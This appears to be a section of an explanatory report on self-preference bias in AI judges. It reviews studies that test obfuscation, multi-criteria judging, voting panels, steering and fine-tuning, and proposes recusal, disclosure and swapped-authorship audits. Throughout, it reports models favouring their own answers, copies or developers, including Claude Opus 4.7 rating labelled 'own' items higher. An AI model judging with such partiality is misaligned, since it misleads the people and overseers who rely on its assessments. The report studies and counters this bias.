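If a judge favours its own text because it recognises it, disguising the text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, and each answer included a short justification. One answer was right and the other wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not a judge, disguised the judge's own justification by replacing two words with synonyms.

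Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered versions of 500 answers. Yet the judges became more willing to accept a rival's right answer over their own wrong one. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Chose the rival's right answer, before | After | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 |
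| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 0.05 |

Most of the wrong votes remained, and Kimi K2 still chose its own wrong answer 68% of the time. Overall accuracy, which also counts cases where the judge's own answer was right, rose for six of the nine judges. It fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which lost more correct verdicts than it gained.

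Reduced self-preference cannot explain all of the improvement. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most overall accuracy, 5.4 points, although Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found no self-preference in that model on the same dataset. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8% of the time even before the change, so hiding the author can hardly explain its improvement. Mahbub and Feng altered only the judge's own answer, which may have put that answer at a slight disadvantage. However, the same alterations affected judges much less when neither answer was their own, which suggests that authorship did influence some judges.

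Judges recognised their own answers more often, and voted for their own wrong answers more often, when each had paraphrased the rival's answer in its own style. The researchers had expected this more thorough disguise to work better. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. For example, if the judge's answer is that a character left the village because he was banished, rewording can't hide that the rival's answer gives love as the reason.

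Agreement explains why some preference remains, but it doesn't easily explain why the preference grew. When a judge paraphrases an answer it considers wrong, it might weaken that answer's argument. The human quality check covered the synonyms, so it doesn't rule this out.

Style still mattered to the stronger judges. In another test, the judge wrote a justification for its rival's correct answer, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong answer. The three stronger judges then accepted the correct answer more often, while the two weaker judges accepted it less often.

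Computer programs are easier to disguise safely, because a test can confirm that the rewritten program still does the same thing. Mahbub and Feng had another model restructure faulty programs written by two Llama models. Each Llama model then compared its own restructured programs with correct ones written by six rival models. Llama 3.3 70B became better at choosing the correct program against five of the rivals, and Llama 3.1 70B against three. Neither became worse against any rival, though some of these comparisons involved only a handful of cases.

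A tender office could not safely swap words in bids, because changing "must" to "should" changes what a firm has promised. It could instead ask for prices, dates and materials in a form with fixed fields, which would leave less prose to judge. This is promising because Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference when their judges compared identically worded choices. But a form would not hide the bidder's plan, and a judge might still favour the plan it would have drawn up.

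### Asking narrower questions

Yang and colleagues tried to limit how much a judge's favourite style affects its view of an answer's other qualities. Their judge compares two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on at least three of the five wins overall. They tested the method on four models that had strongly favoured their own answers.

The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but much of this came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The other three models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two versions of Gemma 3, must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure.

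Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at picking the better of two clearly unequal answers. They did not test the method on models that disfavour their own work, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the method works by making judges choose their own answers less often, it would make those models less fair. The paper also describes the ordinary method inconsistently, as a direct choice between two answers in one place and as separate scores for each answer in another. If the ordinary method used separate scores, some of the improvement may come from comparing the answers directly rather than from the five questions.

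### Adding judges

The majority vote had the largest effect in the hiring study, but it may have worked for the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two added voters, picked the better of two clearly unequal answers only 51% of the time, which is about as good as guessing.

Two coins would have achieved much of the reduction. Suppose a judge chooses its own summary with probability *p*, and each of the other two voters chooses at random. The judge's summary wins if the judge votes for it and at least one coin agrees, or if the judge votes against it and both coins favour it:

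probability that the judge's summary wins = ¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*) = ¼ + *p*/2

This halves the gap between the judge's summary and the applicant's. GPT-4o's gap would fall from 82 points to 41, Llama's from 79 to 39.5, and DeepSeek's from 72 to 36. The actual panel did somewhat better than that, so the small models were not choosing purely at random.

Adding two coin flips to a judge's vote would weaken its good decisions as much as its bias. If a judge picks the stronger of two candidates 90% of the time, a majority vote of that judge and two coin flips picks the stronger one only 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues report how much the vote reduced the bias, but not how well the panel chose between good and bad candidates.

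Capable voters avoid that problem but may share the judge's preference for AI prose. Voting strengthens whatever preference most voters have. If three models each prefer AI-written bids 80% of the time and err independently, a majority will prefer the AI-written bid about 90% of the time. Mahbub and Feng recommend a majority vote among decisive judges, which could reduce each model's preference for its own text but not a preference for AI prose that all the voters share. Reducing that shared preference requires some voters without it, who may have to be human.

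### Changing the model

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove the bias from inside Llama 3.1 8B. The model compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers then added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to Llama's internal activity while it judged. In one method, the vector was the average difference between the activity behind biased and unbiased verdicts. In another, they adjusted the vector step by step until it produced the verdicts they wanted.

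They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on the panel's choices. The table shows how many of the model's original verdicts changed under each method.

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Average difference, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Step-by-step adjustment, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
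| Step-by-step adjustment, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A perfect method would score 100% in the first column of figures and zero in the others. The average-difference method reversed nearly all the model's votes for itself, deserved or not. Suppose that out of 100 verdicts, the model rightly chooses itself 50 times, wrongly chooses itself 20 times and rightly chooses GPT-3.5 30 times, so that 80 are correct. With authorship hidden, the average-difference method would leave only about 49 correct. Fine-tuning would raise the number from 80 to about 82, although it corrects only half of the undeserved votes. Even 82 may be too high if the test reused examples from the fine-tuning.

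The votes counted as undeserved may have been deserved. When people checked the panel's decisions, they agreed with it on 80.2% of all pairs but on only 43.8% of the pairs where it found that the model had wrongly favoured itself. If those people were right, most of the "corrected" verdicts were correct before they were changed. In the labelled test, the prompt also told the model to consider its own writing preferences, so some of the bias there came from the instructions.

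Steering requires access to a model's internal activity. A city that rents a commercial model does not have that access, so it would depend on the developer to train the model to judge fairly.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version published in January 2026 says that Claude should evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, as instructed and without special leniency. It also says that Claude should assess Anthropic's conduct and products as candidly as anyone else's.

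Stating an aim doesn't show that a model meets it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored selections of story ingredients higher when they were labeled as its own, though the constitution's rule against leniency concerns evaluating models. The rule also doesn't address bias against a model's own work, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose equally good answers by other models over its own.

Anthropic and other developers could publish the results of label and authorship swaps in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Buyers would then know how much bias remained in each model they considered.

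### Recusal, disclosure and appeal

A recusal rule, like those for human judges, would bar a model from judging any matter that involves its developer, a copy of itself or its own output. Mahbub and Feng similarly recommend that a model being evaluated not be one of the judges.

The rule is easy to apply to developers. If OpenAI is a party, the court or agency can use a model from another company. It should also exclude models that OpenAI's models helped to train, since AI judges have favoured models they helped to train. A rule about copies is also workable, provided parties must declare which model their agents run on.

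A rule that disqualified a delegate from judging its own model's output would be much harder to apply. Many bidders use chatbots without keeping a record, and a popular model may have helped write half the bids. A firm that disliked the delegate could disqualify it by having the same model write one paragraph of the firm's bid. Replacing the delegate might achieve little, because another model would probably rate the same kind of prose highly. For written work, disguise and testing are more practical than recusal.

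Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators require organisations to disclose whether they use AI to screen résumés and what safeguards they have. Disclosure helps rejected applicants ask informed questions, but naming the exact model in advance also lets applicants tailor their writing to that model's preferences. An agency could publish its test results before the application deadline and name the model afterwards.

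The right to appeal to a person helps most if that person reads the original submissions before the model's verdict. Otherwise the reviewer may look only for reasons to confirm it. But many people who lose would not appeal, because a single decision rarely gives them grounds to suspect bias. The agency should also have people decide a random sample of cases from scratch, whether or not anyone appeals.

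### Audits by swapped authorship

Xu and colleagues propose that outside auditors include self-preference in their fairness tests. An auditor could take past cases, change one detail at a time and run each case again.

| What the auditor changes | Bias it can reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The labels "AI" and "human", or "your own" and "another model" | A response to stated identity | The delegate may infer who the parties are from other details |
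| The developer's name, replaced with another company's | Favouring the developer | The facts of the case may still identify the developer |
| A party's own prose, replaced with an AI rewrite of the same facts | A taste for AI prose | The rewrite may deserve a better score because it is clearer |
| The judge's own text, replaced with an equally good text by another model | Self-preference | The two texts may differ in quality |

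Such an audit does not need to be large. With about 100 pairs of equally good bids, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the 64% preference for AI-written bids in the earlier tender example, at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a 55% preference with the same reliability would take about 800 pairs. The pairs must come from different cases, because running one case 800 times shows only how the delegate treats that case.

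Yang and colleagues recommend repeating such checks regularly. The auditor should also include pairs in which one bid is clearly better, because otherwise a delegate that chose at random would pass.
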